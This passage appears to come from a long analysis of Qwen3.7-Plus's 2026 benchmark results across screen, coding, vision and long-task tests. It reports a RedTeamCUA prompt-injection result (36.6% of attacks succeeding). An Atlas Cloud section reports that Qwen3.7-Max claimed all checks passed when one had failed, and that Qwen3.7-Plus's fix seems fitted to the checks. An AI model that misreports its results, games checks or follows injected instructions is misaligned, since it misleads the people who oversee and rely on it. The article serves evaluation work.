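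Now suppose that each model can detect a missed click and try up to two more times. If the tries are independent, the success rates rise to 95% and 84%. Better planning can then put the second model ahead. If the first model chooses the right sequence of actions 75% of the time and the second 90%, they finish about 72% and 75% of the tasks. The planning rates are invented, and a real model may repeat the same wrong click, but the example shows why detecting mistakes and choosing the right steps can matter more than first-click accuracy. Many desktop tasks also have large buttons or keyboard shortcuts, so the model may never need to hit a 32-pixel icon.

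The agent framework, the software around the model, also affects the score. Alibaba had reported 38.1 on OSWorld-Verified for Qwen3-VL, while gentic.news lists the largest open Qwen3-VL model at 66.7, apparently with a more elaborate framework. If both figures are right, the framework made more difference than a new generation of Qwen did.

The official leaderboard has categories meant to control for this. Yutori's copy of it, *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, includes one for models that work without typed code or an accessibility tree (a text description of the elements on the screen). The leading models in that category had a limit of 100 steps. Alibaba's 73.3 came from its own testing, and the launch reports don't give the step limit it used.

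None of these tests directly measures the hybrid agent. ScreenSpot Pro tests a single click, AndroidWorld mainly tests operating apps through the screen, and Terminal-Bench uses only a command line. A model could do well on all of them and still be poor at deciding when to switch from the screen to a command. A suitable test would give the same tasks to an agent with only a screen, one with only a command line and one with both, and compare their success rates and costs.

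### Terminal work, coding and planning

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, such as configuring a server or repairing a program that won't compile, and scripts check the final result. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 70.3, ahead of the more expensive Qwen3.7-Max at 69.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 67.9.

That lead depends on which models Alibaba included. GPT-5.4 appears in reports of Qwen3.7-Plus's vision and screen results, but Digital Applied and FindTube don't mention it in their accounts of the coding results. OpenAI had reported a score of 75.1 for GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, using a different framework. That score isn't strictly comparable with Qwen3.7-Plus's, but the omission makes it hard to treat Qwen3.7-Plus as the overall leader.

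SWE-bench Verified contains 500 bug reports and similar requests from real software projects, which people have checked for quality. The agent edits the code without seeing the tests used to grade its work. According to SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5*, its change must resolve the issue and pass the tests. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 77.7, compared with 80.8 for Opus 4.6 and 80.6 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

SWE-bench Pro requires longer and harder code changes. FindTube lists scores of 59.5 for Kimi K2.6, 59.0 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 58.8 for GLM-5.1 and 57.6 for Qwen3.7-Plus. Opus 4.6 scored 57.3, so Digital Applied was wrong to place Qwen3.7-Plus below it. All five scores are within 2.2 points of each other, but trailing the other Chinese models is still awkward for Alibaba because developers could download their weights and not those of Qwen3.7-Plus. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers more programming languages,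 Qwen3.7-Plus scored 75.8 and Opus 4.6 scored 77.5.

Opus 4.6 had a larger lead in general agent work. It scored 70.4 on Claw-Eval, a set of practical agent tasks, compared with 62.7 for Qwen3.7-Plus. On BFCL-V4, which tests whether a model calls the right tool with the right input values, Opus 4.6 scored 76.7 and Qwen3.7-Plus scored 72.9. According to Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3.7-Max scored 65.2 on Claw-Eval and 75.0 on BFCL-V4, two to three points higher than the cheaper Qwen3.7-Plus on each test.

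These results also matter for screen agents. An agent that buys a server has to interpret the request, choose tools and remember constraints, and reading the screen accurately can't make up for a mistake in any of these.

Alibaba particularly emphasised planning. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Launches Qwen3.7-Plus, AI Swine Diagnosis Assistant and Model Studio CLI* singles out "complex multi-step planning" and the optimisation of programs for graphics chips, but gives no scores. Alibaba reported a score of 62.3 on Deep-Planning, which requires plans for trips or purchases that meet many conditions at once. For example, a cheaper hotel might fit the budget but make it impossible to reach a museum before it closes. The Decoder reported that Qwen3.7-Plus led in planning. However, the Qwen team created Deep-Planning, so the test may reflect the kinds of planning the team had already worked on.

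### Science questions, pictures and long texts

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote them to be difficult even for people who can search the web. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 90.3, between DeepSeek V4 Pro at 90.1 and Opus 4.6 at 91.3. Only a few questions separate models that score around 90%, and some of those questions may have faulty answers.

Models can differ more on Humanity's Last Exam, which has about 2,500 questions from specialists in many fields. Most require a short exact answer rather than multiple choice. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 34.7, well above its predecessor but below Opus 4.6 at 40.0 and Qwen3.7-Max at 41.4. FindTube reports that DeepSeek's model also beat Qwen3.7-Plus. The cheaper model most likely knows fewer obscure facts or reasons less reliably about them, but the score doesn't show which.

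The vision results were more favourable to Qwen3.7-Plus. BabyVision tests basic skills that need little language or specialist knowledge, such as matching shapes or following a line through a tangle. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 64.7, compared with 55.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 53.1 for GPT-5.4 and 12.6 for Opus 4.6. It also beat Opus 4.6 by 86.9 to 73.9 on RealWorldQA, which uses everyday photographs. Most of that lead came from earlier generations, as Qwen3.6-Plus had scored only 1.5 points less.

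The gap narrowed when models had to search the web. On MMBC, one of the tests that Alibaba Cloud groups under multimodal search, Qwen3.7-Plus and Opus 4.6 tied at 46.3. FindTube puts the other models between 18 and 28. The test requires finding information online as well as understanding an image, so Opus 4.6 could apparently make up for weaker vision with better searching or reasoning.

Alibaba also reported 90.3 on MathVision, a set of competition problems with diagrams, and 85.9 on CharXiv, which asks about charts from scientific papers. These skills help an agent read dashboards and technical drawings. The Decoder reported that Qwen3.7-Plus scored below both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on MedXpertQA-MM, which requires specialist medical knowledge to answer questions about images and patient details.

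MRCR-v2 tests recall from long conversations. For example, a user might ask for eight different poems about rivers among hundreds of other requests, then ask for an exact copy of the third. Searching for "river poem" would find all eight, so the model has to keep track of their order. A script scores the answer by how closely it matches the original. Alibaba's version has eight similar passages in up to 128,000 tokens, according to Alibaba Cloud's published notes on Qwen3.7-Max.

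Qwen3.7-Plus scored 91.7, compared with 84.0 for Opus 4.6 and 74.4 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Digital Applied treats this as support for the model's million-token context window, but the test covers only about an eighth of that length. It also uses only text, so a good score for copying poems doesn't show that the model can remember what was on earlier screens when it works as an agent with 50 screenshots in its history.

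### How many tasks separate the models

Some of these differences are much smaller than they look. The table shows the gaps as numbers of tasks. The margin is an approximate 95% range for Qwen3.7-Plus's score, assuming the benchmark is a random sample of similar tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Gap to highest listed rival | Gap in tasks | Margin, in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ScreenSpot Pro | 1,581 | +10.9 | 172 | ±2.0 |
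| AndroidWorld | 116 | +10.3 | 12 | ±7.1 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 369 | −1.7 | 6 | ±4.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | +2.4 | 2 | ±9.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | −3.1 | 16 | ±3.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | −1.0 | 2 | ±4.1 |

The ScreenSpot Pro lead is far too large to be due to chance, whether or not the test conditions were fair. The AndroidWorld lead is probably real too. On the other four benchmarks, the gap is smaller than the margin of error, and on Terminal-Bench and GPQA Diamond it is about two tasks.

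These margins are somewhat too wide for comparing models, because all the models attempt the same tasks. A 16-task gap would be strong evidence of a difference if one model solved 16 tasks that the other failed and failed none that the other solved. It would be weaker evidence if the model solved 50 that the other failed and failed 34 that the other solved, and total scores can't distinguish these cases.

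An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so averaging several runs gives a steadier estimate of its performance. Alibaba averaged five runs for Qwen3.7-Max on Terminal-Bench, but this doesn't make the benchmark's 89 tasks more representative of a customer's work.

### Alibaba's test conditions

Alibaba Cloud's May notes on Qwen3.7-Max probably also describe many of the tests of Qwen3.7-Plus. Alibaba seems to have reused at least part of the comparison, since several rival scores are the same in the accounts of both models, including 80.8 for Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified and 67.9 for DeepSeek V4 Pro on Terminal-Bench.

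Alibaba ran the SWE-bench tests in its own agent framework, which gave the model a command line and a tool for editing files. This simple design shouldn't favour Qwen much by itself, but nobody outside the company can repeat the test exactly. The score of 80.8 for Opus 4.6 matches the one Anthropic had published, which suggests that Alibaba copied it instead of running the model in the same framework. If so, each company tested its own model in its preferred conditions. That may be a reasonable comparison of best efforts, but a gap of three points could come from the frameworks.

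Alibaba took more care with SWE-bench Pro, correcting faulty tasks and running all the models on the corrected version. Faulty tasks can reject good solutions, so this should make the comparison more accurate, but the scores can't be compared with results on the public version.

If Qwen3.7-Plus had five hours per task on Terminal-Bench, as Qwen3.7-Max did, some of its 8.7-point improvement over Qwen3.6-Plus may have come from the longer time limit. The slower machine may have offset part of that advantage.

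The largest uncertainty is whether all the models ran with thinking enabled. Digital Applied reported that Alibaba disabled thinking on ScreenSpot Pro and OSWorld, and warned that the rivals may have had it enabled. Alibaba's comparison lists them as "GPT-5.4 (xhigh)" and "Opus 4.6 Max", which are high reasoning settings. If only Qwen3.7-Plus ran without thinking, the comparison may have been unfair to it. Its 73.3 on OSWorld-Verified would then be impressive, since an agent that skips reasoning at each step is usually faster and cheaper.

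If Alibaba disabled thinking for every model on ScreenSpot Pro, the labels are misleading and the rivals ran without a feature that their makers recommend for difficult work. The effect could be large, given GPT-5.2's earlier score with reasoning and Python. The setting may also differ between tests. GPT-5.4's 75.0 on OSWorld-Verified matches OpenAI's own figure, so it almost certainly includes reasoning, but its ScreenSpot Pro score could be from a new run without it.

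System prompts, the standing instructions that come before a question, can also raise scores. For reasoning tests, Alibaba recommended one telling Qwen3.7-Max that its reasoning effort was "xhigh" and that it should check its assumptions. If Alibaba did the same for Qwen3.7-Plus, customers who omit the prompt may get shorter reasoning and slightly worse answers than the published scores imply.

Some of the tests are also Alibaba's own. One is QwenVision2Code, which tests writing code from images, and Alibaba Cloud lists it among the tests that the model leads. The notes for Qwen3.7-Max describe a similar internal test, QwenWebDev. A program displays the web pages that each model writes, an AI judge compares them, and the results are turned into ratings like those of chess players. These ratings only show how a model compares with the others in the group. The judge may also prefer a polished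 page over one whose buttons work, and outsiders can't check its decisions without the pages and the judge's instructions.

Internal tests can still be useful to the developer because their questions are less likely to have leaked into training data, but they are much less useful to a customer comparing companies. Alibaba has published one of its agent benchmarks, QwenClawBench, and publishing the others would largely solve this problem.

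Alibaba published many unfavourable results, including losses to Opus 4.6 and to Chinese models that are cheaper to obtain, so selective reporting is less of a concern than if it had published only wins. But a model tested on about 40 benchmarks will probably lead a few of them by luck, so its consistent lead across several screen and vision tests is stronger evidence than first place on any single one.

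### Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were already out

The Claude and GPT models in Alibaba's comparison were no longer the newest when Alibaba published it. Claude Opus 4.6 was two versions behind, since gentic.news dates Opus 4.8 to May 2026 and lists an Opus 4.7 before it. On 1 June, Digital Applied was already offering to compare Qwen models with GPT-5.5.

Alibaba may have had an innocent reason for using Opus 4.6 rather than Opus 4.8. Running dozens of benchmarks takes time, and a model released days before a launch is difficult to include. Alibaba had also used Opus 4.6 for Qwen3.7-Max, and keeping the same rivals let readers compare the two Qwen models. Even so, a customer choosing a model in June could buy Opus 4.8 and needed to know how Qwen3.7-Plus compared with it.

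The published results are closer to a ceiling than a floor for how Qwen3.7-Plus stood against Claude, because a better Claude model makes Alibaba's relative position worse. FindTube pointed out the problem but still called the results a "useful floor". If Claude's low ScreenSpot Pro score came partly from shrunken screenshots, support for larger images could raise it a lot without any general improvement in the model. The wide gap on that benchmark is therefore not enough reason to think, as FindTube did, that a new Claude was unlikely to close it.

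Qwen3.7-Plus was still much cheaper than newer rivals such as Opus 4.8, which gentic.news lists at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, about 12 and 16 times Qwen3.7-Plus's basic Singapore prices. A company that wants an agent to fill in thousands of simple forms may accept scores a few points lower in exchange for the lower price. Lower scores are harder to accept when a failure could do serious damage, such as when the agent changes a running server. The newer models were also soon well ahead on desktop tasks. By 1 August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had an official score of 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified, according to Yutori.

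## June to September 2026: what independent tests found

Independent tests supported some of Alibaba's published scores on short questions, but Qwen3.7-Plus rarely finished long tasks. Artificial Analysis measured 90.0% on the GPQA Diamond science questions and 33.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, according to the model catalogue LLMBase. Both results are within 1.3 points of Alibaba's. The model completed three of the 108 long computer tasks in another test.

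### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena's rankings come from users' votes between two anonymous answers. Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents, so Arena gives each model a rating R that takes its opponents into account. The ratings predict the chance that model A beats model B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A program then finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. If A wins 60% of its votes against B, its rating should be about 70 points higher. If B also wins 60% against C, the formula predicts that A would beat C about 69% of the time, even if no visitor has compared them.

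A ten-point rating lead corresponds to winning 51.4% of votes, so users can find it hard to distinguish models several places apart in the ranking. Ratings are also less certain when they are based on few votes. After 100 votes, a 60% win rate could reflect a true lead of anything from almost 0 to about 140 points.

In May, the preview of Qwen3.7-Plus ranked about 16th among models on Vision Arena, according to Atlas Cloud, a company that sells access to AI models. Qwen's X account wrote "Alibaba #6 in Text, #5 in Vision", giving Alibaba's ranks among companies, but some coverage mistakenly reported that the model itself ranked fifth.

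Vision Arena ranks a company by its best model. If Qwen3.7-Plus was Alibaba's best, the 15 models above it came from just four companies, which is plausible because a company can have several models on the list.

### Atlas Cloud's afternoon of tests

Atlas Cloud also ran its own tests in one afternoon, using an early-access version of Qwen3.7-Plus. It benefits from attracting customers to the models it sells, but it published unfavourable results and a list of limitations. It compared only Qwen models and ran each test once.

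In the main test, an agent had to repair ten bugs. Qwen3.7-Plus fixed all ten, while Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.6-Plus fixed nine each. Atlas Cloud copied the repaired code to a separate environment and ran the 27 checks again, so the scores didn't depend on the agents' own reports. Qwen3.7-Max had reported that all 27 checks passed, but one had failed.

That failure is weak evidence that Qwen3.7-Plus was better. The faulty function read JSON, a common data format, and hid errors by returning an empty result. Qwen3.7-Max made it raise an error for invalid input, which many programmers would consider the right repair. But Atlas Cloud's checks required an error for the input "bad" and a returned value for "this is not json {". Qwen3.7-Plus satisfied both by returning an error report if the input contained a bracket and raising an error otherwise. This repair looks fitted to the checks, and a programmer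 might prefer Qwen3.7-Max's. Ten bugs, like the ten tests in the Stocks demonstration, are also too few to measure reliability.

Atlas Cloud then tested the models on 15 problems from AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition. With thinking mode on, Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.7-Max each solved 14, but Plus took an average of 113 seconds per problem and Max took 303. With thinking off, Plus solved 12 in about 25 seconds each. Thinking used 4.6 times as many output tokens. Plus solved all eight primary-school problems in both modes, so the extra tokens brought no benefit there.

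Qwen3.7-Plus's training data may have included solutions to the AIME 2025 problems. Atlas Cloud chose these problems because it expected them to be too recent to be included, but they had been public for more than a year before the model's release, and Atlas Cloud checked the answers against two websites.

The image test had only two pictures. For a picture of red and blue blocks, the model answered "blue, orange", which Atlas Cloud nevertheless marked as correct. The model described an official sample photograph named "dog_and_girl" as a group of people beside a train. Such a complete mismatch could mean that the image didn't reach the model properly, and Atlas Cloud didn't report trying again. Its advice to test 20 to 50 images from one's own work is more useful than either result.

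### Why the Intelligence Index score fell from 53 to 26

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of about ten tests that Artificial Analysis runs under the same conditions for every model. Artificial Analysis describes it as primarily a test of English text, so it barely covers operating a phone or computer through its screen.

Soon after its release, the model scored 53.3, according to Design for Online's *Qwen*. In September it scored 26. The first score is from version 4.0 of the index and the second is from version 4.3, so the difference doesn't show that the model got worse.

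The best evidence comes from three tests that stayed in the index. The model's score rose from 33.4% to 36% on Humanity's Last Exam, from 45.5% to 46% on the coding test SciCode, and from 65% to 73% on AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long texts. Artificial Analysis corrected AA-LCR's answer key between the two scores, which may explain the larger rise on that test.

The other tests became much harder. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced its terminal and customer-service tests and dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond and added two tests based on office work and long documents. Artificial Analysis then added an even harder terminal test and a new test of business software in version 4.3 of its index. These changes removed the tests on which Qwen3.7-Plus had scored highest: the original customer-service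 test (93%), GPQA Diamond (90%) and IFBench (78%).

Artificial Analysis makes such changes when the best models score too close together for a test to separate them. Version 4.0 had itself lowered the top score from 73 to 50 or less, according to VentureBeat. Other models also lost points during 2026:

| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Version 4.3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 53.3 | – | 26 |
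| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.2 | 46 | – |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | – | 42 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 60 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 63 | 51 |

The version 4.1 figure for Claude Opus 5 comes from a minor update that Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in August. Gemini's score fell about 11 points between versions 4.0 and 4.1, and MiMo's fell 16 between 4.1 and 4.3. Subtracting both drops from 53.3 gives 26, the later score of Qwen3.7-Plus. The exact match is partly luck, but a drop of this size was evidently normal for a model at its level.

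MiMo lost more points than either Claude model when the tests became harder between versions 4.1 and 4.3, which suggests that the older tests understated the difference between mid-range and leading models. Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 5.0.1, so the score of 26 can't be compared with the newest results either.

### How it compared with GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, scored 44 on version 4.3 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, compared with 26 for Qwen3.7-Plus, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol (xhigh) vs. Qwen3.7 Plus*. At the higher "max" setting, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.

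| Test | What it tests | Qwen3.7-Plus | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Difficult tasks in a command line | 1% | 25% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Work across several business apps | 17% | 55% |
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 913 | 1,435 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Professional work tasks | 886 | 1,585 |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 12% | 28% |
| CritPt | Physics research problems | 9% | 29% |
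| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 36% | 47% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 46% | 57% |
| AA-LCR v1.1 | Reasoning over long texts | 73% | 82% |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge, with a penalty for errors | 1 | 21 |

The scores for AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA are ratings similar to Arena's. To include them in its index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. The 699-point gap on GDPval-AA therefore becomes 35 percentage points, which adds 3.5 points to the index gap because the test has a 10% weight. By the same calculation, AA-Briefcase and AutomationBench-AA add another 5.8 points. These three agent tests make up 30% of the index but account for about half of the 18-point gap.

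AutomationBench-AA has 657 tasks in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. For example, an agent might have to update four customer records without contacting one particular customer. If it updates three correctly, it gets 75% for the task, but if it also emails that customer, it gets zero. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 17% overall, which doesn't show whether it mostly left work unfinished or often broke such restrictions. Broken restrictions would worry a company more, and the two problems need different safeguards.

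### From 70% to 1% on Terminal-Bench

Alibaba reported 70.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus on Terminal-Bench 2.0, while Artificial Analysis measured 1% on version 4.0. Both can be right because version 4.0 is harder. Its 66 tasks cover fields including software, science, security and hardware, and Artificial Analysis ran each one three times. FlowHunt, which sells software for building AI agents, lists the result as 1.0%, or two successes in 198 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in about 50 attempts.

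Longer tasks also leave more room for mistakes. If one model gets each step right 97% of the time and another 99%, and neither can recover from a mistake, they complete about 69% and 89% of 12-step tasks but only 1% and 22% of 150-step tasks. The step counts are invented, but the completion rates are close to the measured ones.

The test conditions may have contributed too. Alibaba probably gave its model up to five hours per task and used a framework of its choice, whereas Artificial Analysis used its own standard set-up. These differences could explain a gap of several points, but are unlikely to explain one of 69. Artificial Analysis had measured 47% for the same model on Terminal-Bench Hard, the test in version 4.0 of the index, so its procedure didn't prevent the model from doing terminal work.

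The 70.3% score is the better guide to tasks like those in the older test. Neither score is much help in predicting performance on jobs of intermediate length, and a customer would learn more from trying the model on their own tasks than from averaging the two scores.

### Price per token and cost per task

Artificial Analysis combines token prices by assuming that 70% of tokens are cached input, 20% new input and 10% output. On this measure, Qwen3.7-Plus cost $0.27 per million tokens and GPT-5.6 Sol $3.08, or about 11 times as much. But an average task in the index cost $0.33 with Qwen3.7-Plus and $1.18 with GPT-5.6 Sol, or 3.6 times as much.

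| Average per task | Qwen3.7-Plus | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cost | $0.33 | $1.18 |
| Output tokens, including reasoning | 36,000 | 20,000 |
| Reasoning tokens | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| Time spent generating output | 616 seconds | 295 seconds |

Qwen3.7-Plus wrote 1.8 times as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol, but this explains little of the difference in cost. With GPT-5.6 Sol's token counts, its average task would have cost about 11 cents instead of 33. At $1.60 per million tokens, the extra 16,000 output tokens account for less than 3 of those 22 cents. The rest must have come from input, perhaps because Qwen3.7-Plus took more steps, sent longer histories or made less use of the cache. A company that wants to reduce its bill should therefore look at the length of the agent's history before trying to shorten its reasoning.

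The extra output matters more for time. Qwen3.7-Plus also generated tokens slightly more slowly than GPT-5.6 Sol, at 56 per second compared with 65, so it took about twice as long per task. It was faster on a single short question, delivering a 500-token answer in 47 seconds, including reasoning, compared with 58 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In June, Atlas Cloud measured about 205 tokens per second on its mathematics test, but the early-access version it used may have had few other users, so customers can't count on that speed.

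GPT-5.6 Sol costs 3.6 times as much per task as Qwen3.7-Plus, so it is cheaper per success whenever Qwen3.7-Plus succeeds less than 28% as often. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Qwen3.7-Plus succeeded about 4% as often. At each model's average cost per task, one success there would cost about $33 with Qwen3.7-Plus and $5 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The real costs may differ, since long terminal tasks probably use more tokens than average.

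By then, customers who didn't need the particular strengths of Qwen3.7-Plus could also choose cheaper models with higher scores. Artificial Analysis listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at 38 points and $0.18 per task, and the open-weight GLM-5.3-Flash at 42 points and $0.25.

### Three of 108 long computer tasks

The tests above mostly use text, commands or software interfaces. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tests longer work on a computer screen. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours each, about 48 times as long as those in the original OSWorld.

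In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads the company's rules, matches receipts in an email account to charges in a bank account, and finds missing employee details in an earlier report. A new email can arrive halfway through and change what the agent should do. A program then checks many parts of the final result, so an agent can earn partial credit without completing the task.

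| Model | Tasks completed | Partial credit | Cost per task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.60 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | $3.80 |

Qwen3.7-Plus ran with thinking off, while the other models had it on. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could also send several actions at once. The comparison may therefore understate what Qwen3.7-Plus can do, but it would have needed a large improvement to catch up with those two. Its gap to MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.6 is two tasks and could easily be due to chance.

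Total cost divided by completed tasks was about $137 for Qwen3.7-Plus, $351 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $52 for MiniMax M3. Qwen3.7-Plus's low figure is less attractive because a person would have to check all 108 results to find the three correct ones.

*OSWorld 2.0* also provides some evidence about the hybrid agent that Alibaba advertised. XLANG Lab measured how often agents wavered between writing code and using the screen. Qwen3.7-Plus and MiniMax M3 did this most, at rates of 18% and 24%, and also had the most runs with no credit. The pattern comes from one run per model, so it doesn't prove that the wavering caused the failures. But it suggests that a model with both methods also needs to choose well between them.

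Alibaba's own *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* lists the same scores for Qwen3.7-Plus.

### Familiar and unfamiliar apps

*SoftwareGym* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 244 tasks from the original OSWorld, in well-known programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice, and on 120 tasks in 12 desktop apps that AI agents had written for the study. Each model had three attempts at each task, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

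| Model | OSWorld tasks solved | New-app tasks solved |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.8% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 70.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 67.6% | 38.3% |

Qwen3.7-Plus was close to GPT-5.4 in familiar programs but solved about half as many tasks in the new ones. The scores of GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 barely changed, so the new tasks weren't simply harder. The most likely explanation is that Qwen3.7-Plus relies more on experience with particular programs. Companies with their own internal software should be especially careful about relying on its OSWorld scores.

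The new apps may have favoured OpenAI's models, because agents running on GPT-5.5 wrote them. That can't fully explain the result, as Gemini and Kimi also did much better than Qwen3.7-Plus.

Although three attempts should have raised it, the familiar-program score of 67.6% is also below the 73.3% that Alibaba reported on OSWorld-Verified. The two figures don't directly conflict, because Jin and colleagues used a subset of the tasks, a limit of 100 steps and the benchmark's standard framework.

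Qwen3.7-Plus solved 22.5% of the tasks on the new apps in a single run. If every task had the same chance of success and the attempts were independent, it would have solved about 53% within three attempts. It solved 38.3%, which shows that it kept failing many of the same tasks. A framework that retries failed tasks would fix some failures, but fewer than expected from the single-run score.

### Instructions hidden on the screen

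The safety figure most directly relevant to Qwen3.7-Plus comes from Alibaba, not an outside tester. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a paper about another Alibaba screen agent, includes results from RedTeamCUA, a benchmark that tests agents against prompt injection (instructions hidden in what they read).

A model listed only as "Qwen3.7" completed 70.5% of the users' tasks, and 36.6% of the attacks succeeded. This was probably Qwen3.7-Plus, because the agents worked from screenshots and Qwen3.7-Max accepts only text.

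If each attack succeeded independently at that rate, at least one of five attacks on an agent would succeed about 90% of the time. Most web pages contain no such attack, so the risk in ordinary use is much lower. But an agent that reads emails or web pages from strangers could encounter one at any time.

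## July to December 2026: the models that followed

Alibaba released Qwen3.8 in August 2026 and Qwen4 in November. Neither generation seems to have included a Plus model, so Qwen3.7-Plus was still the newest Plus model in early December. New customers had less reason to choose it by then. One newer Qwen model cost about half as much and another was free to download, and in Alibaba's tests both operated a phone at least as well as Qwen3.7-Plus.

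### Qwen-UI-Agent, a specialist in operating screens

In July, a separate Alibaba group, the MAI-UI team, described Qwen-UI-Agent, a model built mainly to operate phones, computers and websites. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* presents Qwen3.7-Plus as a competing model. The team built the main version of Qwen-UI-Agent, which has 27 billion parameters, from the open Qwen3.5-27B, not from Qwen3.7-Plus. It also prepared training data using "strong foundation models" that the report doesn't name, so Qwen3.7-Plus may have contributed indirectly.

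AI agents produced most of that data. They filled simulated phones with consistent records, such as the emails, photos and calendar of a student preparing a research paper. A language model then proposed tasks, and coding agents wrote a verifier, or checking program, for each one. Several models tried each task, and an AI judge compared the verifier's results with what had happened on screen. About 10,000 tasks passed these checks.

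After each round of training, another agent read the failures, separated the model's mistakes from faults in the software, and grouped the mistakes by cause. The next round concentrated on the most common and serious causes. The team calls this loop a data flywheel. People designed and supervised it, but agents did most of the work.

The model first learned to imitate good steps from recorded attempts, including attempts that failed overall. It then received rewards for single actions, to correct habits such as repeating a click that does nothing or stopping before pressing "Save". Finally, it practised whole tasks, some more than 100 steps long, with up to 10,000 simulated environments running at once.

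In this last stage, the model attempts each task several times. An attempt gets a reward r of 1 if the verifier accepts the result and 0 if it doesn't. The training program then compares it with the other attempts at the same task:

A = (r − average r) / (standard deviation of r)

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets an A of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then reinforces the attempts with a positive A and discourages the others. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every A is zero and the task contributes nothing to training. The team therefore used most of its computing power on tasks that the model solved some of the time, and occasionally retried the ones it had always failed in case it could now solve them.

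All the steps in an attempt share one result, so this method also reinforces any pointless clicks in a successful attempt. More attempts help average this out, which is one reason long tasks need so many simulated devices.

The table compares the finished model with Qwen3.7-Plus. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Qwen3.7-Plus | Qwen-UI-Agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| ScreenSpot Pro, without zoom | 68.9 | 76.6 |
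| ScreenSpot Pro, with zoom | 79.0 | 81.5 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 73.3 | 79.5 |
| OSWorld 2.0, tasks completed | 2.8 | 13.9 |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | 59.0 | 73.6 |
| MobileWorld-Real (physical phones) | 72.7 | 92.2 |

Qwen-UI-Agent relied heavily on the hybrid approach that Alibaba had advertised for Qwen3.7-Plus, mixing typed commands with clicks. Typed commands made up 41% of its actions on OSWorld-Verified and 55% on OSWorld 2.0. Its results suggest that this approach can work well with enough training, but the two models differ in too many other ways for the scores to isolate its effect.

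The ScreenSpot Pro results also weaken one of Alibaba's main claims from June. The 79.0 that Alibaba published at launch matches the score with zoom, which lets a model examine an enlarged part of the screenshot. Without zoom, Qwen3.7-Plus scored 68.9, less than a point above the 68.1 that Alibaba listed for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Gemini's score was also without zoom, nearly all of the 10.9-point lead came from zoom.

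### Why Qwen3.7-Plus struggled on real phones

MobileWorld-Real consists of 409 everyday tasks in 104 mostly Chinese apps, run on physical phones with live accounts. Qwen3.7-Plus completed 72.7% of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 86.2%. On AndroidWorld, which uses a simulated phone, Alibaba had reported that Qwen3.7-Plus scored ten points higher than Gemini.

The MAI-UI team reviewed every failed attempt by Qwen3.7-Plus on this benchmark and on AndroidDaily, another test on real phones:

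| Main cause of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---:|
| Misreading the screen | 24.7% |
| Not finding a deeply buried function | 19.5% |
| Pop-ups, CAPTCHAs and blank pages | 18.2% |
| Repeating actions that didn't work | 14.3% |
| Mishandling sliders and date pickers | 9.1% |
| Losing track of finished work | 6.5% |
| Other | 7.7% |

In one typical error, the model mistook the grey hint in a search box for typed text and kept trying to delete it. In date pickers, it swiped the same distance each time and overshot the date in both directions.

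The team attributed the model's weak performance to a lack of practice on physical phones. That fits its poor results on unfamiliar desktop apps, but it can't be the whole explanation. The team believed most models had little such practice, yet Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 85% on the same phone tasks.

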